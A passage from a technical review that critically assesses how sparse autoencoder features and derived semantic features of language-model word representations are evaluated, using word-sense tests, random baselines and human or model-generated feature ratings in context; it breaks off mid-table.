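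Gemma-2-2B is much more capable than GPT-2 small, so its low score probably doesn't mean that it fails to distinguish the senses. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that SAEs need separate tuning for each model. Another possible reason is that they chose words that are single tokens in GPT-2 but may not be in the other models. The most active feature in Gemma may also represent something other than word sense.

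Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge this last limitation of PS-Eval, that the most active feature may reflect something unrelated to the word's meaning. They suggest using the whole distribution of features instead. However, if researchers compared those distributions with a cosine, the test would no longer be sensitive to rotation.

### Comparing activation functions

Minegishi and colleagues also report that, among their own SAEs, ReLU had the highest F1, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK. They conclude that a better trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity doesn't necessarily produce better features. One appendix caption ranks JumpReLU first, but this is probably a mistake, since the text beside it describes a different comparison and the tables support ranking ReLU first.

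F1 is a poor basis for the rest of this ranking. On balanced data, accuracy follows from F1 and recall:

accuracy = 1 − recall × (1/F1 − 1)

The table applies this formula to the scores from layer 4. The JumpReLU version here adjusts its threshold during training.

| SAE | Recall | F1 | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | .903 | .762 | .72 |
| JumpReLU, starting threshold .001 | .995 | .667 | .50 |
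| TopK, k = 384 | .620 | .655 | .67 |

This JumpReLU SAE gave nearly every pair the same top feature, which is almost equivalent to labelling every pair "same". Its F1 is still higher than that of a TopK SAE whose accuracy is 17 points better. The same TopK setting has an implied accuracy of only .52 in layer 6, so TopK is not reliably good either. ReLU leads in both layers, but its implied accuracy of .72 is higher than the .66 that Minegishi and colleagues report elsewhere for a ReLU SAE of the default size in layer 4, and the two figures may come from different runs.

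The comparison also does not isolate the activation function, because the SAEs differed in sparsity too. The ReLU SAE had 531 active features on average, while the JumpReLU SAEs had between 729 and 831, about as many as GPT-2's 768 dimensions. JumpReLU's designers wanted sparse features, but these SAEs were less sparse than the ReLU one. The result is therefore better evidence about these settings than about JumpReLU in general.

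The effect of SAE size was clearer among smaller SAEs. In layer 4, accuracy rose from .60 with 8 features per input dimension to .67 with 64, then fell to .66 with 128. Minegishi and colleagues interpret this as saturation, but a one-point change is within the noise, and the largest SAE was the most accurate in layer 6.

### Specificity and random choices

Deeper layers separated different senses more often, and specificity rose from about the sixth layer. SAEs trained on the output of GPT-2's attention mechanism, which moves information between words, had higher specificity than those trained on other parts of the same layer. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that deeper layers and attention help the model distinguish senses.

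This is plausible, but high specificity alone is weak evidence for it. An SAE whose top feature changed erratically would separate nearly all the pairs, both "different" and "same". The SAEs trained on attention output had a lower F1, and SAEs in deeper layers had a higher reconstruction error. At the default size, accuracy was .66 in layer 4 and .64 in layer 6, so overall accuracy did not improve around the start of the rise.

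Minegishi and colleagues warn about this weakness themselves and calculate how an SAE with random activations would score. Their appendix puts the probability that two random choices from 24,576 features agree at about 3.3 × 10⁻⁹. That is the probability of drawing one particular pair of different features. Whatever the first choice is, the second matches it with probability

1/24,576 ≈ .00004

The published figure is about 12,000 times too small. Correcting it hardly changes the scores, because random choices would still produce an average of only about .02 matches across the 556 "same" pairs. Specificity is still almost 1, accuracy .50 and F1 close to zero.

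The larger problem is that this baseline is too easy to beat. It chooses a new feature at random for every sentence, ignoring the activation. By contrast, an SAE with fixed random weights would often give similar activations the same top feature, so it might separate some senses without having learned anything, just as a random projection of BERT does.

Minegishi and colleagues also trained a more demanding baseline, an autoencoder without the sparsity penalty. The sparse version beat it on accuracy, precision, recall and F1, so sparsity seems to help. When a word had different meanings in two contexts, the cosine distance between its SAE features was larger than the distance between its raw activations. But they report this only for these "different" pairs. Sparse vectors tend to overlap less, so the distances may have grown for "same" pairs as well.

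### Recovering known features from synthetic data

Researchers can check an SAE's features directly on synthetic data, because they choose the true features before training. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and treated each one as a feature. They made each artificial activation by adding about 20 of these directions with random strengths. They then trained TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. BatchTopK applies the TopK limit to a whole batch, so the number of active features can vary between inputs, and Matryoshka nests smaller sets of features inside larger ones.

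For each true feature, they found the SAE direction with the highest cosine similarity to it. They also measured explained variance, the R-squared of the reconstruction.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs had an explained variance of about .67 but recovered almost none. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a match with a cosine above .8. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, explained variance was about .71 for all four designs, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the other designs recovered 7% to 9%.

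The second result is less severe than it sounds, because the features the SAEs recovered were almost all among the most common. Korznikov and colleagues chose frequencies such that the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activations. An SAE that found exactly those features would miss 92% of the features but only about 45% of the activations. Uneven frequencies can't explain the first result, because the features in that test were equally common, and three designs still reconstructed the data fairly well using directions that were almost all wrong.

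Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit on active features leaves less room for alternative solutions. The same ranking appeared on SynthSAEBench, a larger synthetic test with correlated and hierarchical features. With 20 active features, the average best cosine was .64 for TopK and between .31 and .44 for the others. TopK comes last in PS-Eval's published ranking by F1, so the two tests give conflicting results about which design finds better features.

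Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, treat doing well on synthetic data as a minimum requirement for an SAE design. The data is made by adding feature directions together, as SAEs assume, so a design that fails on it is unlikely to work on a real model. Success is weaker evidence because real features may not have this form. They also found that one design, Matching Pursuit, improved reconstruction without learning the true features.

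### Freezing parts of an SAE at random

On real activations the true features are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues used random baselines. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B in the normal way, then trained others with some parts fixed or restricted:

- A Frozen Decoder keeps its random starting directions, while the encoder learns when to use them.
- A Soft-Frozen Decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine of at least .8 with its starting direction.
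- A Frozen Encoder keeps the random weights that determine when each feature responds. Only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

They compared these with fully trained SAEs on four measures. The first is explained variance. For the second, interpretability, one language model described a feature from passages that activated it, and another used the description to predict which of 100 further passages would activate it. The third, sparse probing, tests whether the single most useful feature can identify a labelled property, such as a topic or profession. For the fourth, causal editing, researchers transfer some feature activations from one word to another, for example from *Tokyo* to *Paris*. The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

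The trained SAE scored .90 on interpretability, compared with .87 for the best baseline. It scored .72 on sparse probing, where the best baseline scored .69, and .72 on causal editing, where the best baseline scored .73. The baseline used in these comparisons varies by measure, as the results for BatchTopK show.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | .852 | .721 | .720 |
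| Soft-Frozen Decoder | .785 | .659 | .728 |
| Frozen Decoder | .570 | .692 | .554 |
| Frozen Encoder | .475 | .638 | .641 |

No single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. The causal editing score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that did nothing would score about .5. The Frozen Decoder's gain over .5 was only about a quarter of the trained SAE's. In a later layer of Gemma and in a Llama model, even the trained SAEs scored between .51 and .53, so causal editing is of little use for judging the baselines there.

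The Soft-Frozen Decoder, which did match the trained SAE on causal editing, is less random than it seems. A direction with a cosine of .8 to its starting point r can be written as

w = .8r + .6u

where u is any direction at right angles to r. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random r is nearly at right angles to any given true feature. Training can therefore turn u towards that feature and reach a cosine of about .6 with it, while the best of the SAE's 73,728 random starting directions would typically reach only about .1. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the restricted directions have practically no chance of aligning exactly with an arbitrary feature, which is true. But they can align with it partly, and partial alignment may be enough for good scores. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the required cosine to .95, which lowers the limit from .6 to about .3, causal editing fell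 from .728 to .681 and sparse probing from .659 to .637.

The sparse probing results are the strongest evidence against the usual measures. The trained SAE scored 22 points above chance (.50), the Frozen Decoder 19 and the Frozen Encoder 14. Korznikov and colleagues explain that with tens of thousands of features, some will match a labelled property by accident. WiC-based tests of SAEs could have the same problem if researchers searched a large dictionary for features that separate two senses.

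### How firm the comparison is

Korznikov and colleagues use the word "match" for these results, but it is too strong. They trained each version three times and tested whether the full SAE was better. It was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. With only three runs per version, a non-significant result may only mean the experiment was too small to detect a difference.

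*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measured how much scores vary when researchers repeat an evaluation on the same SAE. If each SAE is scored once, a difference must be at least .035 to be reliable in single-feature probing, and at least .016 in automatic interpretability. By these thresholds, the probing gap between .69 and .72 could be noise, while the interpretability gap between .87 and .90 would be real but small. The thresholds are a rough guide because Chanin used a different SAE, and they don't include variation between training runs. Chanin also found that two other common measures got worse as SAEs trained for longer, and recommends a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five.

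No published reply seems to defend the standard measures against the frozen baselines. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising evaluation methods, not rejecting SAEs. They ran the baselines on TopK and found them competitive with the trained version on real activations. They infer that TopK succeeded on synthetic data only because that setting was simple. That doesn't follow, because they relied on the same measures that they believe can't be used to tell whether features are meaningful, so TopK might find better features in real models without scoring higher.

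*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that, in many settings, SAEs had similar interpretability scores whether they were trained on a language model with random weights or on a trained one. A high score therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects something the language model learned.

Even for a random network, the interpretability test may show that a feature's description fits. A feature of such a network could respond only to words about time, and "words about time" would then be an accurate name for it. Unlike PS-Eval, the interpretability test would usually give lower scores to swapped descriptions, because a description of cooking would predict the activity of a time feature badly. An accurate name may be enough for someone who wants a readable description of words in context, but someone who wants to know how the model works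 also needs evidence that the model uses the feature.

Even as a test of a feature's description, Korznikov and colleagues' test is lenient, because half of its passages came from random text in which the feature was inactive. A description that is too broad can still separate these from the active passages. Kantamneni and colleagues give the example of a feature described as "mentions of living rooms", which responded to an English phrase rather than to living rooms. It identified the phrase almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of .99, but this fell to .64 when they translated the sentences into French.

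### SAE probes against simple baselines

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE features are more useful than the activations they come from. They used 113 classification datasets, with tasks ranging from recognising front-page headlines to judging grammar. For each task, they selected the SAE features whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this with methods such as logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks, all trained on the raw activations.

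To make the comparison fair, they imagined a researcher who picks the best method for each task using validation data, then scores it on separate test data. When SAE probes were added to the options, this researcher chose them in 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result became slightly worse. SAE probes gave no consistent benefit with little training data, unbalanced classes or mislabelled examples, and they often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data.

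Weak baselines can make SAE probes look more useful than they are. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets when all probes used only the last token of each text. The figure rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use all tokens but the baselines still used one. It fell to 8.7% when they added a baseline that could also use all tokens.

SAEs sometimes helped with interpretation. One feature appeared to detect ungrammatical text, and many of the labels it conflicted with in a well-known grammar dataset turned out to be doubtful. But a logistic regression on raw activations led to the same discovery.

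These results don't show that the features are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that probing is a proxy, and that even a model's true features might offer only a small advantage over ordinary probes.

### Running PS-Eval with frozen baselines

Korznikov and colleagues did not run PS-Eval, and no published study seems to have tried it with their baselines. The experiment would be simple because the sentence pairs and training methods already exist. The Frozen Encoder is the most important comparison, since PS-Eval depends only on which feature the encoder activates most. A Frozen Decoder still has a trained encoder, so a good score for it would not show that random features can pass PS-Eval.

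If a Frozen Encoder scored close to .66 on GPT-2 small, the public SAE's result would mostly reflect the similarity of GPT-2's activations. A score near .50 would show that training had aligned individual features with word senses. The dataset is large enough to detect a difference of about 16 points, but probably not one of three points.

A newer test uses several features instead of one. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) divides the score that a language model gives a word among sparse features, then uses those contributions to predict the word's sense in CoarseWSD-20, a dataset with broad sense distinctions. For each sense, it selects the eight features whose contributions in the training sentences differ most from those for the other senses. It then chooses the sense whose eight features contribute most in a new sentence. The method scored 89.9, 92.3 and 79.8 on three models and beat a control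 that selected features using shuffled sense labels.

The control makes it unlikely that the method succeeds only because it searches through many features. In one model, features related to insects contributed more to *bug* in a sentence about insects, and features related to software contributed more in a sentence about software. But as in PS-Eval, the score doesn't depend on whether those descriptions of the features are correct.

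## Collecting human feature ratings for words in context

A few research groups have asked people to rate the features of words in phrases or sentences. These ratings supply the feature values that sense labels lack. The datasets are small, but they penalize a method that predicts high Vision where people report high Harm.

### Adjectives paired with nouns

The smallest useful context is one other word. Van Dantzig and colleagues (2011) published ratings for 774 property-object pairs, two for each property. Participants rated the property from 0 to 5 on sight, hearing, touch, taste and smell. *Abrasive* was rated 4.81 for touch when paired with sandpaper and 2.37 when paired with lava, although most dictionaries would probably list both uses under one sense.

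Turton and colleagues used these ratings in their Experiment 2. They ran each pair through BERT-large as a two-word text, extracted the property's vector at every layer, and trained a small network to predict each of the five ratings. They tested the networks on pairs not used in training. For comparison, they repeated this with the property's static Numberbatch vector and with the average of its two BERT vectors. The table gives the R-squared at the best layer for each rating.

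| Rating | Numberbatch | BERT, averaged over both pairs | BERT, each pair separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | .377 | .532 | .652 |
| Hearing | .651 | .722 | .793 |
| Touch | .516 | .556 | .660 |
| Taste | .428 | .611 | .800 |
| Smell | .377 | .610 | .740 |
| Mean | .470 | .607 | .729 |

The paper gives the Numberbatch mean as .523, but its five entries average .470. Sight and smell have the same entry, so one of them may be a copying error. The printed mean would be right if one of these two entries were .643. Whichever Numberbatch mean is correct, BERT has the highest mean when it represents each pair separately.

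The averaged vector is the more useful comparison because it comes from the same model. It is identical for both pairs, so a network must predict the same rating for both. For the touch rating of *abrasive*, the best single prediction is 3.59, which is off by 1.22 points for each pair. The rise in mean R-squared from .607 to .729 therefore suggests that the networks used information about the object.

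They may have used it in a simple way. Taste improved most, and much of a taste rating may depend on whether the object is food. A network could detect that from information about the object in the property's vector, even if the vector didn't encode how the object changes the property. A network given the static vectors of both words would test this fairly, but Turton and colleagues didn't include one.

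They also don't say whether they kept the two pairs of a property together when they divided the data into ten parts. If they didn't, about nine in ten test pairs had their partner in the training data. A network using averaged vectors might then learn 4.81 as the touch rating for *abrasive* from the sandpaper pair and return it for lava, where the correct rating is 2.37. This would exaggerate the advantage of separate vectors.

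A larger limitation is that these networks learned from ratings in context, while the networks that produced the 65 derived features learned only from the Binder norms, which rate isolated words. Experiment 2 is good evidence that BERT's vectors contain information about features in context, but it doesn't show that the networks trained on the Binder norms extract this information correctly. Turton and colleagues could have tested this, since the Binder norms have counterparts for all five ratings. For example, they could have run "abrasive lava" and "abrasive sandpaper" through those networks and checked whether the predicted Touch value was higher for sandpaper.

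### Homonyms with separate norms

Chronis and colleagues used the separate McRae entries for 20 homonyms as gold labels for words in sentences.

1. They retrained their methods on all the words in the norms except the homonyms.
2. They collected sentences with the homonyms from a large corpus of mostly American news text and computed the derived features of each occurrence.
3. They compared the highest-ranked features with those that participants had listed for the intended sense. In "I watered my flowers with the hose", the correct features are those of the garden hose, not the legwear.

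They scored each ranking by its average precision, which in its usual form is

AP = (1/k) × Σ P(i) × hit(i), for i from 1 to k

Here k is the number of features people listed for that sense, P(i) is the share of the first i predictions that are correct, and hit(i) is 1 if prediction i is correct and 0 otherwise. If people listed four features and only the first and third predictions are correct, the score is (1 + 2/3) / 4, or .42. Regression and the neural network both averaged .50 on the McRae norms, while label propagation averaged .30.

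Chronis and colleagues did not include a method that ignores the sentence, but a rough calculation shows what one might score. A list that alternated between correct features of the garden hose and of the legwear, starting with the intended sense, would score about .33 with 12 features. A real method would make other mistakes too and score lower. The score of .50 is therefore reasonable evidence that the features followed the sense, but label propagation's .30 is not.

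The results for the Buchanan norms are less clear. Chronis and colleagues write that the best method scored .42, but their table has .58 for label propagation trained on clusters of occurrences. If the .58 is correct, a method that hardly reflected word sense on SemCor did best on Buchanan. The same method scored only .25 when trained on single averages, so a misprint seems more likely. All the Buchanan scores (.25, .33, .42 and .58) are also twelfths, which is odd because they should be averages over as many as 1,093 cases. This may be a coincidence, but the Buchanan scores are not a safe basis for choosing a method.

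Unlike WiC, this test would detect swapped feature names, because a method that assigned "worn on legs" to a garden hose would lose precision. But every sentence with the same sense has the same gold features, so the test can't show whether features respond to smaller changes in meaning. Its homonyms are also among the easiest cases, because their meanings are unrelated and mostly concrete. The Binder norms have no such entries, so the test doesn't work for their 65 features.

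### Sensory and bodily ratings for 448 sentences

In *Contextualized Sensorimotor Norms*, Trott and Bergen (2022) collected ratings for 112 ambiguous English words, each in four short sentences. For *bat*, the contexts include a furry bat, a fruit bat and a wooden bat. They took their procedure from the Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms, which cover nearly 40,000 words rated in isolation.

Participants rated how much they experienced what the word referred to, from 0 to 5. One group rated six kinds of perception: vision, hearing, touch, smell, taste and interoception (sensations inside the body). Another group rated actions with five body parts: the hand and arm, foot and leg, mouth and throat, head, and torso. Each participant rated about 60 sentences and never saw the same target word twice, so nobody could compare two uses of *bat* directly. After exclusions, 283 students remained, and every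 sentence had at least ten raters for perception and ten for action.

Trott and Bergen measured agreement by correlating each participant's ratings with the average of everyone else's. They report average rank correlations of .64 for perception and, in two stages of data collection, .47 and .50 for action. These figures exclude the participants who agreed least with the others. They also appear to combine all the dimensions, which may overstate agreement about context. Vision ratings were generally high and taste ratings low, so a participant who gave every word the same profile would still agree somewhat with the rest.

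The ratings for *market* varied a lot with the sentence. People rated *market* in "fish market" and "flea market" much like the isolated word, except that "fish market" differed on the smell and mouth/throat dimensions and "flea market" on the foot/leg dimension. "Housing market" and "stock market" had lower ratings on almost every dimension, especially vision. A sense label could separate the places from the financial markets, but not the fish market from the flea market. Trott and Bergen chose *market* because its ratings varied so much, so it isn't a typical word.

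In their data, the Lancaster ratings of isolated words were closer to the ratings of a word's dominant sense, the one that comes to mind most readily, than to those of its other senses, although the effect was small. If the Binder ratings have the same bias, networks trained on them get less accurate targets for rarer senses.

Trott and Bergen then tested whether the ratings contain information that BERT's cosines lack. For all 672 pairs of sentences with the same target word, they predicted how related people had judged the word's two uses to be. Their statistical model included the cosine distance between the BERT vectors, whether the uses had the same sense, and whether the word was a homonym or polysemous. Adding the distance between the two sets of sensory and bodily ratings improved the predictions (χ² = 36.74, p < .001). People tended to judge two uses as less related when the ratings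 for those uses differed more.

Part of this effect could come from the words that distinguish the sentences, such as "furry" and "wooden". Trott and Bergen checked this by adding the distance between the Lancaster ratings for those two words, where available, as a predictor. The ratings in context still improved the predictions, so they captured more than the sensory associations of the neighbouring word. Whether two uses had the same sense remained by far the best predictor of relatedness.

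The comparison with BERT is limited because it used a single cosine from the final layer, a layer that was never the best source of features in Tikhomirova and Wulff's study. Experiment 2 suggests that a network trained to extract smell or touch from BERT might recover information that the cosine doesn't reveal.

Trott and Bergen propose their norms as a "challenge set" for language models, and the norms could also be used to test derived features. About eight of the 11 dimensions have close counterparts in the Binder norms: Vision, Audition, Touch, Taste, Smell, Head, UpperLimb and LowerLimb. A researcher could compute these eight features for all 448 sentences and compare them with the human ratings. The comparison would not test harm, time, social interaction or emotion. Trott and Bergen also acknowledge that their raters were all undergraduates and that the sentences were handmade.

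### Sentences written to raise or lower one feature

*SCRIBE* (Kolling, Moussa and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to collecting Binder ratings in context. The method prompts four open language models to rate how strongly each of the 65 features applies to a word in a given sentence, on the Binder scale from 0 to 6, and averages their ratings. To validate the method, Kolling and colleagues also collected 11,983 ratings from 921 people.

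They collected the human ratings in four steps.

1. They chose 54 of the 65 features. For eight of the others, including Taste and Slow, the Binder norms had too few words at some level of the scale. They also left out Temperature, Weight and Texture, which each combine two opposite ratings.
2. For each feature, they chose six words, two each with low, middle and high Binder ratings. They later dropped one combination because of a faulty sentence, which left 323 combinations of a word and a feature.
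3. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote two sentences for each combination, one to lower the feature and one to raise it. For *bus* and Motion, they were "The bus was parked at the station" and "The bus sped down the highway".
4. People rated the word on that feature alone, in one of the two sentences or without any sentence. Each of the 969 resulting items received between eight and 20 ratings.

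Kolling and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, their ratings are the first human norms of features that depend on context. Earlier ratings by van Dantzig and colleagues and by Trott and Bergen cover only sensory and bodily features. The new data also include features such as Harm, Social and Time.

No sentence has ratings for all the features. People rated the parked bus and the speeding bus for Motion, but they did not rate either sentence's bus for Loud or Harm. The data can therefore show whether a method changes the intended feature, but not whether it wrongly changes others. The sentences also make the intended feature unusually obvious. For example, to raise Angry for *thunder*, the model wrote "The loud thunder made me furious."

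| | Sentence lowers the feature | Word alone | Sentence raises the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean human rating | 2.67 | 3.23 | 4.23 |
| Mean SCRIBE rating | 1.58 | 2.18 | 3.54 |
| Correlation between the two | .69 | .73 | .64 |
| Highest expected correlation | .86 | .92 | .85 |
| Share of that maximum | 81% | 80% | 75% |

For 46 of the 54 features, the average human rating followed the expected order across all three conditions. Sentences meant to lower a feature had no effect when its rating was already low, presumably because it had little room to fall. SCRIBE reproduced the overall order, and still did so when Kolling and colleagues removed the model that had written the sentences. But its ratings were about 0.7 to 1.1 points too low on average, which a correlation doesn't reveal. Anyone interpreting an individual value would need to correct for this.

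A method could correlate fairly well with the human ratings by knowing only the word and ignoring the sentence. Among the sentences meant to lower a feature, the average human ratings were 1.73, 2.75 and 3.52 for combinations with low, middle and high Binder ratings. Predicting these three averages from the Binder level alone would give a correlation of about .57, while SCRIBE reached .73 when Kolling and colleagues scored it against all the ratings. For sentences meant to raise a feature, the same calculation gives .62, compared with .67 for SCRIBE. The Binder-level predictions have an advantage because they use averages from the data they are scored on.

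A more demanding test would compare how people's ratings and SCRIBE's predictions change between a word's two sentences. The average change was 1.56 points for people and 1.96 for SCRIBE. Kolling and colleagues do not report whether SCRIBE predicted larger changes for the same combinations as people did.

They also used SCRIBE to predict brain activity in seven people listening to stories. Ratings that took account of context predicted it better than ratings of isolated words. This result supports the use of context but not the feature names, because the prediction method was ridge regression, which finds weights w that minimise

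‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

Here y is the brain activity and each column of X holds the values of one feature. Swapping the names of two features changes neither X nor y. If we rotate the features by an orthogonal matrix Q, the weights Qᵀw give the same predictions as w did before and have the same length. Neither change affects the brain score, which is a weakness it shares with the cosine.

### How disagreement between raters limits a score

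Even a method that predicted people's average opinion perfectly would not correlate perfectly with a set of human ratings, because the average of eight raters differs from the average of everyone. The size of this effect depends on the reliability of the ratings. For a single rater, reliability is

ρ₁ = variance between items / (variance between items + variance between raters)

It is also the correlation expected between two individual raters. Kolling and colleagues found a reliability of .40 for isolated words, .27 for sentences that lower a feature and .24 for sentences that raise it. The average of n raters is more reliable because individual differences partly cancel out:

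ρₙ = nρ₁ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ₁)

With eight raters, the three values rise to .84, .74 and .72. The expected correlation between true and measured averages is √ρₙ, so the limit for sentences that lower a feature is √.74, or .86. SCRIBE's correlation of .69 is 81% of that limit. Kolling and colleagues calculate that about five human raters would match the average of the eight as well as SCRIBE does.

For isolated words, the original Binder ratings reached only 84% of the limit when compared with the new human ratings. Both sets come from people, so some of the remaining gap may be due to differences in participants or instructions. A method should therefore not be expected to reach 100%, even when the score is corrected for random disagreement.

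Kolling and colleagues suggest that ratings are less reliable in context because people interpret words in sentences more variably. Their figures support this only for sentences that lower a feature. The variance between raters, calculated from the error they report for an average of eight raters, is about 2.9 for isolated words, 3.6 for sentences that lower a feature and 2.8 for sentences that raise it. Raters therefore disagreed no more about sentences that raise a feature than about isolated words. Reliability fell for these sentences because they pushed most ratings towards the top of the scale, so the items differed less from one another. Ordinary sentences that leave more variation between items could be easier to rate reliably.

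These variances also show how hard it is to measure a single change. An individual rating typically differed from the average by 1.7 to 1.9 points on a scale from 0 to 6. With ten raters for each of two sentences, the standard error of the difference between them is

√((3.6 + 2.8) / 10) = .80

The 95% interval extends about 1.6 points either way. If the ratings for *lemon* were equally variable, ten raters per sentence could show that peeling it raises Smell by three points, but not distinguish a rise of half a point from no change. Estimating the difference to within half a point would take almost 100 raters per sentence. A score over hundreds of words needs far fewer raters per sentence, because random errors in the individual differences partly cancel out.

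### The cost of full coverage

To give every Binder word ratings in four sentences, on all 65 features and from ten people, researchers would need

535 × 4 × 65 × 10 = 1,391,000 ratings

This is 116 times as many ratings as Kolling and colleagues collected. At the levels they found in context, ten raters would give a reliability of only about .76 to .79. They estimate that reaching .90 would take 25 to 29 raters, which would bring the total to between 3.5 and 4 million ratings.

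The cost depends heavily on how the study is organised. Kolling and colleagues paid each participant two dollars for about ten minutes and got an average of 13 usable ratings from each. At that rate, 1,391,000 ratings would require about 107,000 participants and cost $214,000. Trott and Bergen got roughly 330 ratings per student because each student rated about 60 sentences on five or six scales at once. At their rate, about 4,200 people would be enough. But when people rate many features of one word in a row, their general impression of the word may influence all their answers.

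An evaluation set doesn't need full coverage. A set of 100 words with two sentences each, 20 features and 25 raters would take 100,000 ratings, about as many as Trott and Bergen appear to have collected in total. The set should include features that the sentence is not expected to change, so that a method loses points for changing everything. It should also include pairs of sentences in which the word keeps the same sense, because existing sense labels don't capture differences in meaning within a sense.

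### Ratings from language models

Researchers increasingly use language models to extend human norms because the models can supply millions of ratings cheaply. How far these ratings can replace human ratings depends on how well researchers have checked them against ratings from people.

*AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) describes NOVA, a set of feature norms for isolated words. People first listed features of 786 concrete things. Such lists leave out features that many people would agree with but few would think to list, such as a cello's long neck. Language models then judged whether each of about 8,200 of the listed features was true of each thing, covering more than six million combinations. This raised the average number of features per thing from about 20 to about 700.

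To choose a model, Suresh and colleagues had people judge 10,545 of these combinations, with at least five judgments for each. People disagreed on about 40% of them, so the models were scored on the 6,122 combinations where everyone gave the same answer. The measure was

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of true features the model accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of false features it accepts. The function z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve. The chosen combination of two models scored above 3. A score of 3 could mean, for example, that the models accept 93% of true features and 7% of false ones. Most features are false of most things, so a false alarm rate of 7% would add around 400,000 wrong entries to NOVA. The actual rate may be much lower, but d′ alone doesn't rule this out.

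Scoring only unanimous cases also makes the task easier. For words in context, the disputed cases may matter most, such as whether a raised arm is threatening. A model that does well when raters agree could still do badly on those cases.

Suresh and colleagues also asked 31 students which of two things was more similar to a third. They chose 1,424 questions on which NOVA and the original human feature lists led to opposite answers, and the majority choice matched NOVA's on 86.2% of them. This is strong evidence that the added features improve measures of similarity. It doesn't show that models judge features better than people do, because the human lists contained only the features that people had thought to mention. Like other similarity scores, this test doesn't check whether the feature names are correct.

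*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2025) gives practical advice on producing norms with language models and emphasises validation against human ratings. In its example, a model's estimates of English word familiarity correlated at .8 with human ratings, and at .9 after further training for the task. Conde, Grandury and colleagues point out that human answers are valid measures by definition when the aim is to learn how people rate words, whereas a model's answers need evidence of their validity.

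They also warn that a model may have seen the human norms during training. The Binder norms appeared in 2016, so this could affect SCRIBE's results for isolated words, where its ratings correlated with those norms at .77. It is much less of a concern for the new ratings in context, because Kolling and colleagues collected the human answers themselves and used models from 2023 and 2024.

The wording of the question also matters. When Kolling and colleagues gave the models each feature's name without its definition, the correlation with the Binder norms fell from .77 to .60. A one-word name such as Path or Toward evidently does not convey to a model everything the human raters were asked to judge. A person reading derived features may have the same difficulty.

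SCRIBE's ratings are available for any sentence and all 65 features, but using them as gold labels for features derived from BERT could be circular. SCRIBE's models and BERT both learned from large amounts of text and may make the same mistakes. For example, both may give a high Harm value to the arm of the waving soldier. The derived feature would then be scored as correct because it matches an incorrect label.

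The possible effect is large. Let a be the correlation between SCRIBE and people, and b the correlation between the derived features and SCRIBE. The correlation between the derived features and people must then lie between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If a and b are both .80, which is close to SCRIBE's corrected result for people, the correlation can range from .28 to 1. It would be .64 if the derived features matched SCRIBE only through what SCRIBE shares with people. Mistakes that the derived features share with SCRIBE would lower it, and comparing the two could not reveal those mistakes.

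Researchers could collect human ratings for even a random sample of the sentences the model labeled. They could then check whether the derived features agree with people as closely as the model's labels suggest, and whether the features and labels contain the same errors. The sample should come from ordinary text, because a language model wrote all the sentences in the existing check of SCRIBE. Kolling and colleagues name human judgments of natural text as an important next step.

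## Inspecting feature profiles and predicting how they shift

When nobody has rated a word in context, researchers can still read its derived features and judge whether they fit the sentence. Unlike a cosine, this judgement depends on the feature names, so an attentive reader would probably notice if someone had swapped the names Vision and Harm.

### Reading the features of one word

Turton and colleagues end their Experiment 3 with two such readings, both of words from WiC. They present *building* as a success because its derived features capture its different senses in two sentences. They present *caught* as a failure because one of its two uses has higher values for Biomotion and Body, although WiC labels the uses "same". They conclude that these features fit the physical act of catching something better than catching fire.

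If the cosine for *caught* fell below the cutoff, it would count as one error in WiC's 638 pairs, and the score would not show the cause. The names Biomotion and Body suggest that the features kept the bodily associations of ordinary catching, which could explain the error. A researcher could then look for the same error in "caught a cold" or "caught the train". But Turton and colleagues do not explain how they chose these two examples, so we can't tell from them how often the features succeed or fail.

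### Five uses of *fire*

Chronis and colleagues inspected one word, *fire*, more systematically. They started with five clusters of its occurrences and derived features from each cluster's average BERT vector. They call the clusters figurative, destructive, artillery, cooking and noun compounds (such as "fire brigade"). But in an appendix they call the figurative cluster "transformative", so even the names are open to interpretation.

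The highest features were much the same for every use. "Fire", "light" and "danger" were among the top ten Buchanan features in all five clusters. Chronis and colleagues therefore looked for the features that set each use apart. For feature j and use u, they calculated

dⱼ(u) = fⱼ(u) − ¼ × Σ fⱼ(v), over the four other uses v

and kept the features with the largest positive differences. If "loud" had a value of 3 for artillery fire and averaged 0.5 for the other uses, its difference would be 2.5. The table lists the three most distinctive features of each use.

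| Use of *fire* | Binder | Buchanan | McRae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative | Color, Needs, Harm | animal, color, light | has legs, is hard, different sizes |
| Destructive | Unpleasant, Fearful, Sad | destroy, build, cause | different colors, a mammal, made of paper |
| Artillery | UpperLimb, Communication, Social | act, weapon, kill | a weapon, used for killing, made of metal |
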